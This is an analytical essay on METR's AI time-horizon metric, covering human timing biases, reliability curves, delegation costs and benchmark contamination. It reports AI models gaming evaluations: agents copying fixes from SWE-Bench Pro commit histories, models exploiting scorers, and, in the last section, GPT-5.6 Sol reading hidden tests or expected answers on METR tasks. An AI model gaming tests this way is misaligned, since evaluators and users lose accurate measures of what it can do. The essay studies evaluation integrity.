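In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to the human times. For the 97 HCAST tasks in the original collection, METR had 286 successful timings, or about three per task. It recruited the engineers it timed mainly through its employees' professional network. Witkin calls it unscientific to generalise from so few people in one social circle to software engineers in general.

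He also criticises the pay. METR gave the engineers $50 to $100 an hour, so a slower engineer earned more. It tried to offset this with bonuses. Anyone who succeeded received half their hourly rate times the average time on the task, and the fastest person received a further bonus of their full rate times that average. This gave engineers a real but not overwhelming incentive to hurry. On a task that takes five hours on average, an engineer on $80 an hour could win $400 by finishing first, or earn the same $400 without risk, but only by working five more hours.

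These are good reasons to distrust the claim that a model has a 12-hour horizon. If the people timed on the tasks are slow, the tasks look longer and the models look more capable than they are. Kwa accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR timed. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times as fast as a generally skilled programmer.

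Some of METR's other choices lower its estimates instead. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths, though someone giving up after five hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that counting these attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. Kwa says average task times would rise by about 25% if METR used the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean.

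In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa concedes most of this. He writes that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. But he argues that such errors hardly affect the doubling time, and the arithmetic supports this. If METR's engineers took twice as long as they should have on every task, the whole trend line would be one doubling too high, but its slope would be the same.

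The slope changes only if the error grows with the length of the task. According to Kwa, the longest tasks in the original collection are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a range of 13.3 doublings. The full scale, from one second to 30 hours, is wider, so such an error would matter even less there. If the times are accurate for the shortest tasks and gradually become twice too long for the longest, models have improved by 12.3 doublings in the same period, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 7.6 months. Even if the times for the longest tasks were ten times too long, the doubling time would be 9.3 months, which is still fast exponential growth. Witkin gives no reason to expect an error that large.

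A reanalysis published in late November 2026 under the pseudonym ErnestScribbler supports Kwa from outside METR. It carries the uncertainty in the human times through to the final trend, including the failed attempts and the tasks that nobody finished. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people shifts the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. AI wrote practically all the code, but it is public, so others can check it. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to another set of machine learning tasks and likewise predicts that differences between human baselines affect the level of the horizons more than the doubling time. Its support is weaker because language models estimated all of its human times.

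### What could bend the line

Kwa's defence works for the trend since 2019 but is much weaker for the acceleration since 2024, because the recent models cover only a small part of the range. His colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so if METR systematically misjudges their lengths, it may also be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours about a year later. That is 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.2 months. If METR's task lengths are right around one hour but twice as long as they should be around 12 hours, the horizon doubled only 2.6 times and the doubling time becomes 4.4 months. If the lengths around 12 hours are instead half what they should be, it becomes 2.5 months. An error that changed the long-run doubling time by 8% can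 change the recent one by more than a third.

The known biases also don't all distort the trend in the same direction. Noise makes the longest tasks look longer than they are, which exaggerates recent growth, and the shape of the logistic curve exaggerates it further. But METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, whose times would then be too short to compare with the rest. In that case, recent growth would be faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler says this is the only bias that could change the doubling time and can't be tested with the public data, and asks METR for the data needed to test it.

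One proposal would change the slope much more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% with the success rate of METR's human testers, and defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model succeeds more often than they do. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The new definition avoids the arbitrary choice of 50%, but it can make the horizon very sensitive to small changes. Success rates for both models and people fall as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the point where the two curves cross. When the curves are nearly parallel, a small improvement in the model moves that point a long way. The horizon also depends on how often METR's testers failed the long tasks, so the 1.9-month doubling time may reflect people giving up early as much as models improving.

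The engineers' pay and skill, and the choice of average, mostly raise or lower the whole trend line. The unmeasured lengths of long tasks could bend the recent part of the line, and the unknown relation between time and difficulty beyond 30 hours could bend the part that forecasts extend. Only a large error would remove the recent acceleration altogether. For growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 to match the old seven-month doubling time, the later model's time horizon would have to be about 3 hours instead of 12, which is below METR's confidence interval. A single estimate of a task's length can easily be wrong by a factor of four, but 26 estimates would have to be that wrong on average, and in the same direction.

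## What happens when success must be reliable

The doubling times quoted so far come from 50% horizons. Marcus made that low standard one of his main complaints when Mythos Preview reached the top of METR's chart. He pointed out that models would have plenty of room to improve on the same tasks if METR required 80% or 95% success, and that nobody had data at 95% or 99% to show that the curves would keep rising. METR publishes an 80% horizon, and the formula behind it gives a horizon for any success rate. How much to trust that formula above 80% depends on why models fail long tasks.

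### From 50% to 99% on one curve

In METR's logistic curve, the odds of success are p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon and t is the task's length. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

h_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The bracket equals 1 at 50%, 1/4 at 80% and 1/99 at 99%. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is 1/4 of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of it. A smaller β means a flatter curve and a larger drop in the horizon as required reliability rises. At β = 0.5, the fractions become 1/16 and 1/9,801.

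Two horizons for the same model are enough to calculate β. If Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours (METR says at least 16) and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, the ratio between them is 5.2, so 4^(1/β) = 5.2 and β is about 0.84. Then 99^(1/β) is about 230, and the 99% horizon is 16 hours divided by 230, so the model would be 99% reliable only on jobs that take a person about 4 minutes or less.

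That result is very sensitive to the inputs. Naam gives the model's 80% horizon as about 4 hours. With that value, β is 1 and the 99% horizon rises to almost 10 minutes.

### Three curves for failure

The logistic curve describes how success falls with length without explaining it. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed an explanation in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent runs the same risk of failure for every minute that the task would take a person. The chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by h, as with radioactive decay:

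p = 2^(−t/h), and so h_p = h × log₂(1/p).

On this account, a long task is a chain of steps, and a mistake at any step ruins the whole task. Long tasks fail more often because they have more steps, even if no step is harder than those in a short task. The account has only one parameter, h, and the ratios between horizons are the same for every AI system. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

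A constant risk of failure throughout a task would give Mythos Preview a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, much longer than the logistic estimate. But it would also give an 80% horizon of over 5 hours, while the actual figure is about 3 hours. Mythos Preview fails on shorter tasks more often than a constant risk would predict.

The Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machines wear out, lets the risk change with length:

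p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ), and so h_p = h × (log₂(1/p))^(1/κ).

This is Ord's curve when κ is 1. If κ is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as tasks get longer. Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data, and Barry included it among the alternatives in his note for METR. The two horizons for Mythos Preview give a κ of about 0.69.

| Success rate | Logistic | Weibull | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
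| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 3 h 6 min | 3 h 6 min | 5 h 9 min |
| 90% | 1 h 11 min | 1 h 3 min | 2 h 26 min |
| 95% | 29 min | 22 min | 1 h 11 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 2 min | 14 min |

(The logistic and Weibull columns use both horizons, and the constant-risk column uses only the 50% one.)

The risk of failure per extra minute could fall for two reasons. Agents may go wrong mostly at the start, by misreading the instructions or choosing a bad approach, and be fairly safe once they have started correctly. Or the risk may not fall within any task, but may differ between tasks of the same length. Suppose half of all tasks suit a model and half contain something it handles badly. The model fails many of the unsuitable tasks even when they are short, so as tasks get longer, its successes come increasingly from the suitable ones. The average risk per extra minute therefore falls, even though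 it is constant within each group.

Horizon data can't separate these causes because they record how long each task takes a person, not when the agent went wrong. They also can't show whether 2 or 4 minutes is the better 99% estimate. In Barry's test on hidden task families, the Weibull curve did about as well as METR's.

### How long a delay

For Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon is 5.2 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or 2.4 doublings. If that ratio holds and the doubling time is 4 months, models reach any given length at 80% reliability a little over 9 months after they reach it at 50%. The logistic curve gives a delay of 20 months for 95% reliability and about 31 months for 99%. The 99% delay is 35 months with the Weibull curve and 24 months with constant risk, so the choice of curve affects the date less than it affects the horizon.

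By this estimate, models would complete 16-hour tasks with 99% reliability around the end of 2028. That delay is substantial for a forecast of AGI in 2027 but minor for one in the 2040s. The delay grows with the doubling time and would be four and a half years at the old doubling time of seven months.

Some forecasts already include part of the delay from requiring higher reliability. The AI Futures Project estimates the time horizon a fully automated coder would need at 80% success, so critics who push its forecast back nine months for that level of reliability count the same delay twice.

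### Whether the 80% horizon has kept pace

These delays would get longer every year if 80% horizons grew more slowly than 50% horizons.

METR's 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that 80% horizons followed a similar trend to 50% horizons but were about a fifth as long. Witkin, a critic of the benchmark, agrees that the rate of improvement is similar. The comparison is harder for later models. The 80% figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet below is a rounded one from Epoch AI. Both GPT-5 figures come from tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, and predate METR's enlarged task collection. The 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is calculated from the percentages in Barry's note.

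| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied 99% horizon (logistic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 h | 15 min | 4 | 36 s |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 29 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 | 19 s |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | 16 h or more | 3 h 6 min | 5.2 or more | 4 min |

In a little over a year, from the first model to the last, the 50% horizon grew at least 16-fold (at least 4 doublings) and the 80% horizon about 12-fold (3.6 doublings). The 80% horizon's lag is small given how uncertain the individual horizons are.

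The data available in February 2026 suggested a much gloomier conclusion. Over the previous year the 50% horizon had grown 12-fold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold, so reliability seemed to be falling behind. A commenter under *METR time horizons now 10x year* noted that the two horizons had historically moved together and asked what had changed.

Much of the unusually large gap between Claude Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons is probably statistical. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten METR's fitted curves, which raises a strong model's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon. When Barry changed those failures to successes for Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, while its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. The ratio between the two dropped from about 10 to about 4.5, close to the usual value.

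Errors in the task lengths also lower the 80% horizon. If METR labels a task as one hour when it really takes four, a model's failure on it counts as a failure at one hour, where the model should nearly always succeed. Barry roughly estimates that 80% horizons should be about 20% longer, though he can't rule out anything from 0 to 50%. After he corrected for this noise, the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 was between 5 and 6 on the logistic and Weibull curves.

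The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so it isn't a separate measurement. In his note for METR, Kwa points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks so hard that it solves only a fifth of them, because the extra successes flatten the curve. He calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". The choice of threshold can also change which model leads. Before GPT-5, according to tdo, Grok 4 held the record at 50%, while o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared it at 80%.

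The version of the curve that best predicted the hidden task families gave every model the same β. With a shared β, every model's 50% horizon is the same multiple of its 80% horizon (a little over 5), and both horizons must double at the same rate. That version's success means METR's data contain no dependable sign that models are becoming more or less reliable relative to their 50% horizons, though the data may be too sparse to reveal a modest drift.

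A comparison with the ECI gives a similar growth rate. Naam reports that, among METR's models, a gain of about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 to 16 points a year, the horizon doubles every 3.8 to 4.3 months. For tasks like METR's, then, requiring 80% success makes the forecast dates later but doesn't change the growth rate much.

### Nobody has measured a 99% horizon

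The 99% horizons in the last column of the table come from extending the formula beyond the data, and a slight change in the fitted slope has a large effect on them. The apparent year-long decline in reliability, and the more than tenfold improvement within months that followed, may therefore not have happened.

To measure 99% reliability properly, researchers would need many more tasks. Kwa's note for METR puts the number at about 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of task lengths. A model with a true success rate of 99% would pass 300 different tasks without a failure about 5% of the time, so even a perfect score is only just enough to show that the true rate is probably above 99%. METR had 228 tasks for the whole range from one second to 30 hours.

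The tasks also have to be diverse, because a rare failure usually has a particular cause. If 300 tasks resemble one another, they may not include the one situation in a hundred that would make the model fail.

Measuring a 99% horizon also requires tasks that are almost perfect. If 2% of the tasks have a wrong answer key or instructions that nobody could follow, even a perfect model scores 98%, and METR would have to put every model's 99% horizon at zero. The same benchmark would still be quite good for measuring a 50% horizon, because an error of one or two percentage points hardly changes that result.

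METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time. All three 99% estimates for Mythos Preview (2, 4 and 14 minutes) also fall within Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tiny improvement in the model could move its 99% horizon from one end of the stretch to the other.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That is reasonable, but the failures that remain at high success rates may be of a different kind. One of Barry's alternative curves caps success at 99.5%, assuming that a model sometimes makes mistakes on even the easiest task. If the real cap were 98%, the 99% horizon would be zero until developers reduced those mistakes, and a longer 50% horizon would not be evidence that they were doing so.

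Barry took his cap from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks. By the same strict standard, many skilled workers would also have a 99% horizon close to zero. Employers hire them anyway because someone catches most of their mistakes.

### The same task, several times

A model with a 50% success rate might solve the same half of the tasks on every attempt, or it might have a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. An employer would much rather have the first kind of model, because they would soon learn which tasks to delegate to it. Only testing a model on each task several times can show which kind it is.

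The best-known early experiment is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents on customer service. An agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow the company's rules. The score pass^k is the chance that the agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. In the shop setting, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts, but on only about 25% of tasks eight times out of eight. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, GPT-4o would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because GPT-4o could already do some of the tasks reliably.

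METR's repeated runs show the same mixture on software. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These lengths are around GPT-5's 50% horizon. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its single-attempt success rate is 50%, and its chance of passing six times out of six is about 34%. If attempts were independent, with a 50% chance of success on every task, that figure would be 1.6%. This fits Nguyen and Fithian's data, where a model's attempts all passed or all failed in 83% of pairings.

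This result also counts against constant risk as the whole explanation. If every task of a given length had the same accumulated chance of a slip, a third of them could not fail on every attempt. Differences between tasks must account for much of the curve's shape, however much accidents contribute to the third with mixed results.

Success looks less reliable on the longest tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) looked at the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's collection that should take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

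In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) studied reliability more broadly, scoring 14 models on two benchmarks with twelve measures in four groups: consistency (whether repeated runs agree), robustness (whether the agent still succeeds when instructions are reworded or tools malfunction), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how much harm failures cause). They found that large recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

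This is a more serious challenge to the forecasts than any low 99% horizon, because it concerns the rate of improvement. It doesn't contradict METR's 80% trend, though, since the two define reliability differently. Rabanser and colleagues try to separate reliability from accuracy. A model that goes from solving 40% of tasks to solving 80% may succeed every time on many tasks it used to fail, yet score no better on consistency because it is just as erratic on the tasks at the edge of its ability. That improvement helps an employer who wants a particular job done much more than one who needs to know in advance which jobs will go wrong. The 14 models predate Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, so the finding needs repeating on current models.

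### When delegating pays

Critics often treat reliability as a threshold a model must pass before it is of any use. Epoch AI gave self-driving cars as its example of work that needs 95% or more, and conceded that the right figure in general isn't clear. Kwa puts the threshold at 98% or more, but only for tasks that are both "reliability-critical" and "poorly verifiable".

A small calculation shows why the qualification matters. Suppose a job takes a person 8 hours, and that writing the instructions and checking the result take 1 hour. If the check finds a fault, the person does the whole job from scratch. The expected human time is

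1 + (1 − p) × 8 hours.

At p = 50% this comes to 5 hours, a saving of 3. At 80% it is 2.6 hours, and at 98% it is just under 1.2, so raising p from 80% to 98% saves less than an hour and a half more. In general, delegation saves time whenever instructing and checking take less than a fraction p of the time the job would take without the agent. OpenAI's researchers, for example, use agents heavily even though, by OpenAI's estimate, the agents complete only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

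The calculation assumes that the check catches every fault. Suppose it misses one in ten, and that each missed fault costs L hours to put right later. The expected cost becomes

1 + 0.9 × (1 − p) × 8 + 0.1 × (1 − p) × L hours.

At 80%, delegation is still worthwhile if L is below about 280 hours, and at 50%, if L is below 68 hours. L is comfortably below these limits for most office work, but it may not be for code that protects a bank's accounts.

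Now remove the check altogether. The person spends 15 minutes on instructions and saves 7 hours 45 minutes, but every failure goes through. If a failure costs 400 hours, or ten working weeks, the failure rate has to stay below 1.9%, and the required success rate is indeed about 98%. So the number is right for work in which nobody can see the errors and each one costs about 50 times as much as the job. (The person would also make mistakes. If 1% of their own jobs contained such an error, 97% would be enough for the AI.)

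Retries also help where a program can check the results, but less than they would if attempts were independent. Six independent attempts at a 50% success rate would yield at least one success 98% of the time. With GPT-5's division into thirds, six attempts raise the success rate only from 50% to about 66%, and more attempts can't raise it past two thirds because the model always fails the remaining tasks. Retries help Claude Opus 4.6 more on the tasks longer than eight hours. With a perfect automatic check and enough attempts, it would complete 14 of the 19, compared with only four that a user could depend on it to complete without a check.

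Human review in stages can help more than repetition. If Mythos Preview attempts a 16-hour job in one go, it fails half the time, so a person has to redo 8 hours of work on average. If the job is divided into four 4-hour parts, the logistic and Weibull curves both give about 76% success on each. A person who corrects each part before the next one starts then redoes less than 4 hours in total, on average. Staged review only saves time if the three extra checks take less time than the redoing it avoids, and it doesn't suit work that can't be divided cleanly.

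None of this works if a failed attempt does damage before anyone can check it. An agent can rewrite a function as often as necessary, but it can't unsend an email, and it may not be able to restore a customer's deleted records. In a passage that Witkin quotes, METR acknowledges that very few of its tasks penalize mistakes and lists this among the differences between its tasks and real ones. Its success rates therefore come mostly from work that is easy to retry, and they are a poor guide to other work.

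Checking can also take nearly as long as doing the job. A test suite shows in seconds whether a program runs, but judging a legal opinion or the design of an experiment may require someone to repeat much of the reasoning. If checking takes half as long as the work, an agent that succeeds half the time saves no time.

Checking a model's work may take more effort as time horizons grow. Kwa argues that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix. To estimate a speed-up from time horizons, he says, researchers would have to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the work themselves. This requires data such as screen recordings or code editor logs, which benchmarks do not provide.

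## Whether scores come from leaked answers or cheating

Most benchmarks are scored by a program that runs tests or compares the model's answer with the correct one. If the tests pass or the answers match, the program records a pass, even if the model copied the answer or solved an easier problem than the one set. A person checking the work might notice the copying or the substitution.

### How a score can outrun ability

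The most familiar route is contamination. Developers train models on text collected from the web, so a benchmark published online with its answers can end up in the training data by accident.

Training on near-copies of the test is harder to call a fault. METR's description of the HCAST tasks, which make up most of its collection, includes a short summary of each one. Most of those that take a person about 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning jobs. A developer could buy hundreds of similar exercises and train on them without using METR's own. The resulting model would be better at such exercises, but its longer time horizon would be poor evidence about any other kind of work. Developers also have good commercial reasons to train for programming and security, so this can happen even if they don't care about METR's results.

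Agents can also look up answers during the test. SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, gives the agent a copy of a real software project, which may include its commit history, the record of every change its programmers made. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from these histories.

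Finally, a model can exploit the scorer, for example by finding out what the hidden tests check and producing something that satisfies only those tests. This takes a capable model rather than a leak, so it may become more common as models improve. A fixed set of leaked answers, by contrast, gives every later model roughly the same advantage, so it doesn't make the trend steeper.

### Checks for leaked answers

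Most checks compare scores on old questions with scores on questions the model can't have seen. A little algebra shows what to expect. Suppose a model has memorised a share L of the old questions and gets all of those right, and that it can answer a share q of unfamiliar ones. Its score on the old set is

s = L + (1 − L)q, and so the gap between old and fresh questions is s − q = L(1 − q).

A model that can answer half of the fresh questions will score 10 points higher on the old ones if it has memorised a fifth of them. For a model that can answer 95% of the fresh questions, the same amount of memorisation adds only 1 point. A small gap between a strong model's old and fresh scores can therefore mean either that nothing leaked or that the model would have answered nearly all the questions correctly anyway.

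The cleanest comparison is between a model's scores on the old questions and its scores on new ones written to match them. In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. People wrote about 1,200 new problems without help from language models, and the researchers matched them to the old ones in difficulty. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, GSM1k, than on GSM8K, while the leading models scored about the same on both. Models that were more likely to generate the text of the old problems also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorization caused at least part of the drop.

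Comparing scores on a benchmark and a newly written twin is reliable only if the two sets are equally hard. If the new problems are slightly harder, even a model that never saw the original answers will score lower on them. The comparison also can't detect training on near-copies, because a model trained on thousands of school word problems will do better on both sets.

Another approach is to use questions that didn't exist when the model's training data ended. MathArena tests models on mathematics competitions as they take place. Its 2025 paper found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school competition, because models did better on it than their results on newer competitions would predict. But the leading models also did well on harder 2025 competitions, so leaked answers can't have been the main source of their ability. For programming, SWE-rebench keeps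 collecting new problems from public software projects and marks results where the model came out after the problem did.

Dates rule out an exact copy in the training data, but not a close relative, since people who set competitions reuse ideas. They also don't stop an agent with a web browser from finding a solution that someone posted last week. (Problems that nobody has solved avoid the difficulty altogether, because there is no answer to leak.)

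A benchmark's makers can also keep some tasks private and compare a model's scores on the private and public sets. Every test sends the task's text to whoever runs the model, so when METR tests an open-weight model, it looks for a provider that retains none of the data. The comparison also assumes that the private and public tasks are otherwise alike, which mattered a great deal for METR's own tasks.

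*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested directly for memorization. Models were given the description of a bug and asked which file contained it, without seeing the project's files. They named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, the best-known set of such problems, but at most 53% of the time on projects outside the benchmark, where they had to rely on clues in the description and general knowledge. The gap suggests that models remember something about the SWE-bench projects, though perhaps only how their files are arranged, which any experienced contributor would also know.

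A memory probe can miss the effect of leaked answers, since a model may have learned from a solution without being able to recite it. It can also overstate that effect, because a model that can recite a solution may also have been able to work it out.

These experiments don't establish whether the gap between old and fresh questions is shrinking. The leading models had the smallest gaps in the GSM1k experiment, but they already solved more than 90% of GSM8K, so even if they had memorised a fifth of it, the gap would have been under 2.5 points. Showing that leaks matter less each year would require estimates of L, which is the gap divided by 1 − q, for several generations of models on questions that they still often fail. METR's comparison of public and private tasks in 2026 is more informative about recent models, but it covers a different kind of work, so it can't be combined with the arithmetic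 results to show a trend.

### The SWE-bench audits

In SWE-bench, a model is given a bug report for an open-source program, along with the program's code, and has to fix the bug. The scorer then runs tests based on the fix that the project's programmers made. Those fixes were public from the start, so the benchmark was always exposed to leaks. Its tests were also unreliable. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. For the next year and a half, AI developers quoted their scores on it in nearly every model announcement.

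OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, withdrew that endorsement. OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its model o3 did not consistently solve them. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), the tests for 35.5% of the audited problems depended on function names that the problem never mentioned, and the tests for 18.8% checked unrelated features from other changes to the same project. The audit also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini could reproduce the exact original repair for some problems, so the models must have seen those repairs in training.

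The 59.4% applies only to the problems that a strong model had trouble solving. The 82 problems with faulty tests are 16% of the full benchmark of 500. If a correct repair never passed a faulty test, even a perfect programmer who hadn't seen the original repairs would score about 84%.

Leaked answers raise scores, and over-strict tests lower them. Over-strict tests also favor a model that has memorized the original repair, because it can supply the function name the test requires and pass where a better programmer fails. Near the top of the scale, where most of the remaining problems are faulty, a higher score may mostly reflect better memory.

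The audit left out the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably. Any faults in those problems are probably tests lax enough to pass a wrong fix, since overly strict tests would usually have made o3 fail. We therefore can't tell from OpenAI's figures whether the faults raised or lowered scores overall.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for Verified. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public set of 731 tasks in four programming languages, whereas Verified had only Python. Scale AI, which built the benchmark, chose projects with restrictive licences to discourage developers from training on them, and took some tasks from private projects. Models that scored around 70% on Verified scored about 23% on the public part of the new set. Both contamination of Verified and the longer, harder tasks in Pro could contribute to this drop, and the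 comparison can't separate their effects.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, in less than half a year. In July 2026, its *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reported that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, AI agents with access to each project ran the tests and inspected the files, and five experienced engineers then reviewed each flagged task. The engineers found more faults than the agents did. They judged that 9.4% of tasks had tests with low coverage, which let incomplete solutions pass, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%.

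A separate audit of the whole set, quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguous instructions or tests that were too narrow. Some tests required the exact class names the original programmers had used, and the auditor complained that passing them took mind-reading or memory. The result is reasonably close to OpenAI's 30%, which apparently also includes tests that are too lenient. A separate estimate is useful because OpenAI sells models that compete on this benchmark and has an interest in how people interpret the scores.

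The July figures give a rough check on how much of the rise was genuine. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that passed only the sound ones could score at most 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 75 or so of the roughly 220 broken tasks, through lax tests, lucky guesses, memory or lookups.

The most pessimistic assumption about progress is that the early model passed none of the broken tasks and the later one passed all of them. In that case, the early model would score 23.3/70, or 33%, on the sound tasks alone, and the later model would score (80.3 − 30)/70, or 72%. At least 39 of the 57 points of improvement therefore remain after removing every broken task. Leaks could still have contributed, because the sound tasks were also public. Passing the tests also doesn't show that the repairs were good enough for a project to accept.

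### Public tasks in the time horizon

METR's chart is less exposed to leaked answers than SWE-bench because most of its tasks are private. But Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that leaks could account for much of what the chart shows. He says that about 34% of the HCAST tasks have public solutions and that models have almost certainly trained on them. Barry's note for METR puts the public share at about 15%.

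The two percentages mostly describe different sets. Witkin's 34% is 64 tasks out of all of HCAST, including tasks METR never used for the time horizon. METR's 15% is 34 tasks out of the 228 in its enlarged January 2026 collection: 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks, all 5 from RE-Bench, and one of the 66 very short tasks. Within HCAST alone, the public share is 18%.

Witkin saw that his figure might not fit the smaller selection, and tried to check. He could identify 35 of the 46 task families in the original benchmark. Eleven of those 35 consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another ten had public tasks without public solutions. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but families range from one task to twenty, so a third of the families may not contain a third of the tasks. The definitions may also differ. For example, Barry's count might not include an old competition puzzle if its solution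 was on someone's website but METR had never published one.

Barry recalculated every model's horizon without the 34 public tasks. If models had memorised all 34 (L = 15%), their measured success would reach 50% where their success on unfamiliar tasks was only 41%. On a logistic curve with β = 1, that point lies at 1.43 times the true horizon, so removing the public tasks should shorten horizons by about 30%. Barry found that most 50% horizons moved by only 5–10%, some of them upwards. The 80% horizons moved more, and many recent models did somewhat worse on private tasks alone. Still, the small changes in the 50% horizons are good evidence against wholesale memorisation, at least of the tasks that METR counts as public.

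Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its 50% horizon fell 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average success rate of 25% on four of the five RE-Bench tasks, while Opus 4.6 averaged 97% on the same four.

A jump like that on public tasks looks suspicious. METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on any of the public tasks in the collection. METR also ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry attributes the jump to Opus 4.6 being unusually good at optimisation, which all the RE-Bench tasks require. The model also did well on other optimisation tasks in Anthropic's model documentation.

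Anthropic issued the denial and supplied some of the supporting evidence, so neither is fully independent. The timing helps its case, though, because RE-Bench had been public since 2024. If being on the web were enough to leak the answers, Opus 4.5 should have benefited too. The remaining explanations are deliberate training on the tasks, which Anthropic denies, or a real improvement at one kind of work.

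The 12-hour estimate is weaker even if the model neither cheated nor saw leaked answers. The RE-Bench tasks take people about eight hours or more, and METR had only 31 tasks of that length. Removing five that the model nearly always passes takes away much of the evidence about long tasks. The comparison was meant to be between public and private tasks, but for this model it was mainly between optimisation tasks and the rest. Comparing public optimisation tasks with private ones would have been a better test.

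### Three horizons for one model

Keeping tasks private does not stop a model from exploiting the scorer. METR looks for this using manual checks and automatic flags from language models and keyword searches. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the result. METR's standard rule is to count a pass obtained by cheating as a failure.

In June 2026, METR (2026) found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended almost entirely on this rule. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any public model it had tested in the same basic harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some runs, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

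| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (standard rule) | about 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Leave them out | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count them as successes | over 270 h | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest estimate puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. The highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks.

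The estimates differ so much because METR has few tasks that a strong model fails. If the cheating attempts count as successes, hardly any failures remain, and the curve falls to 50% only far beyond the longest task. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

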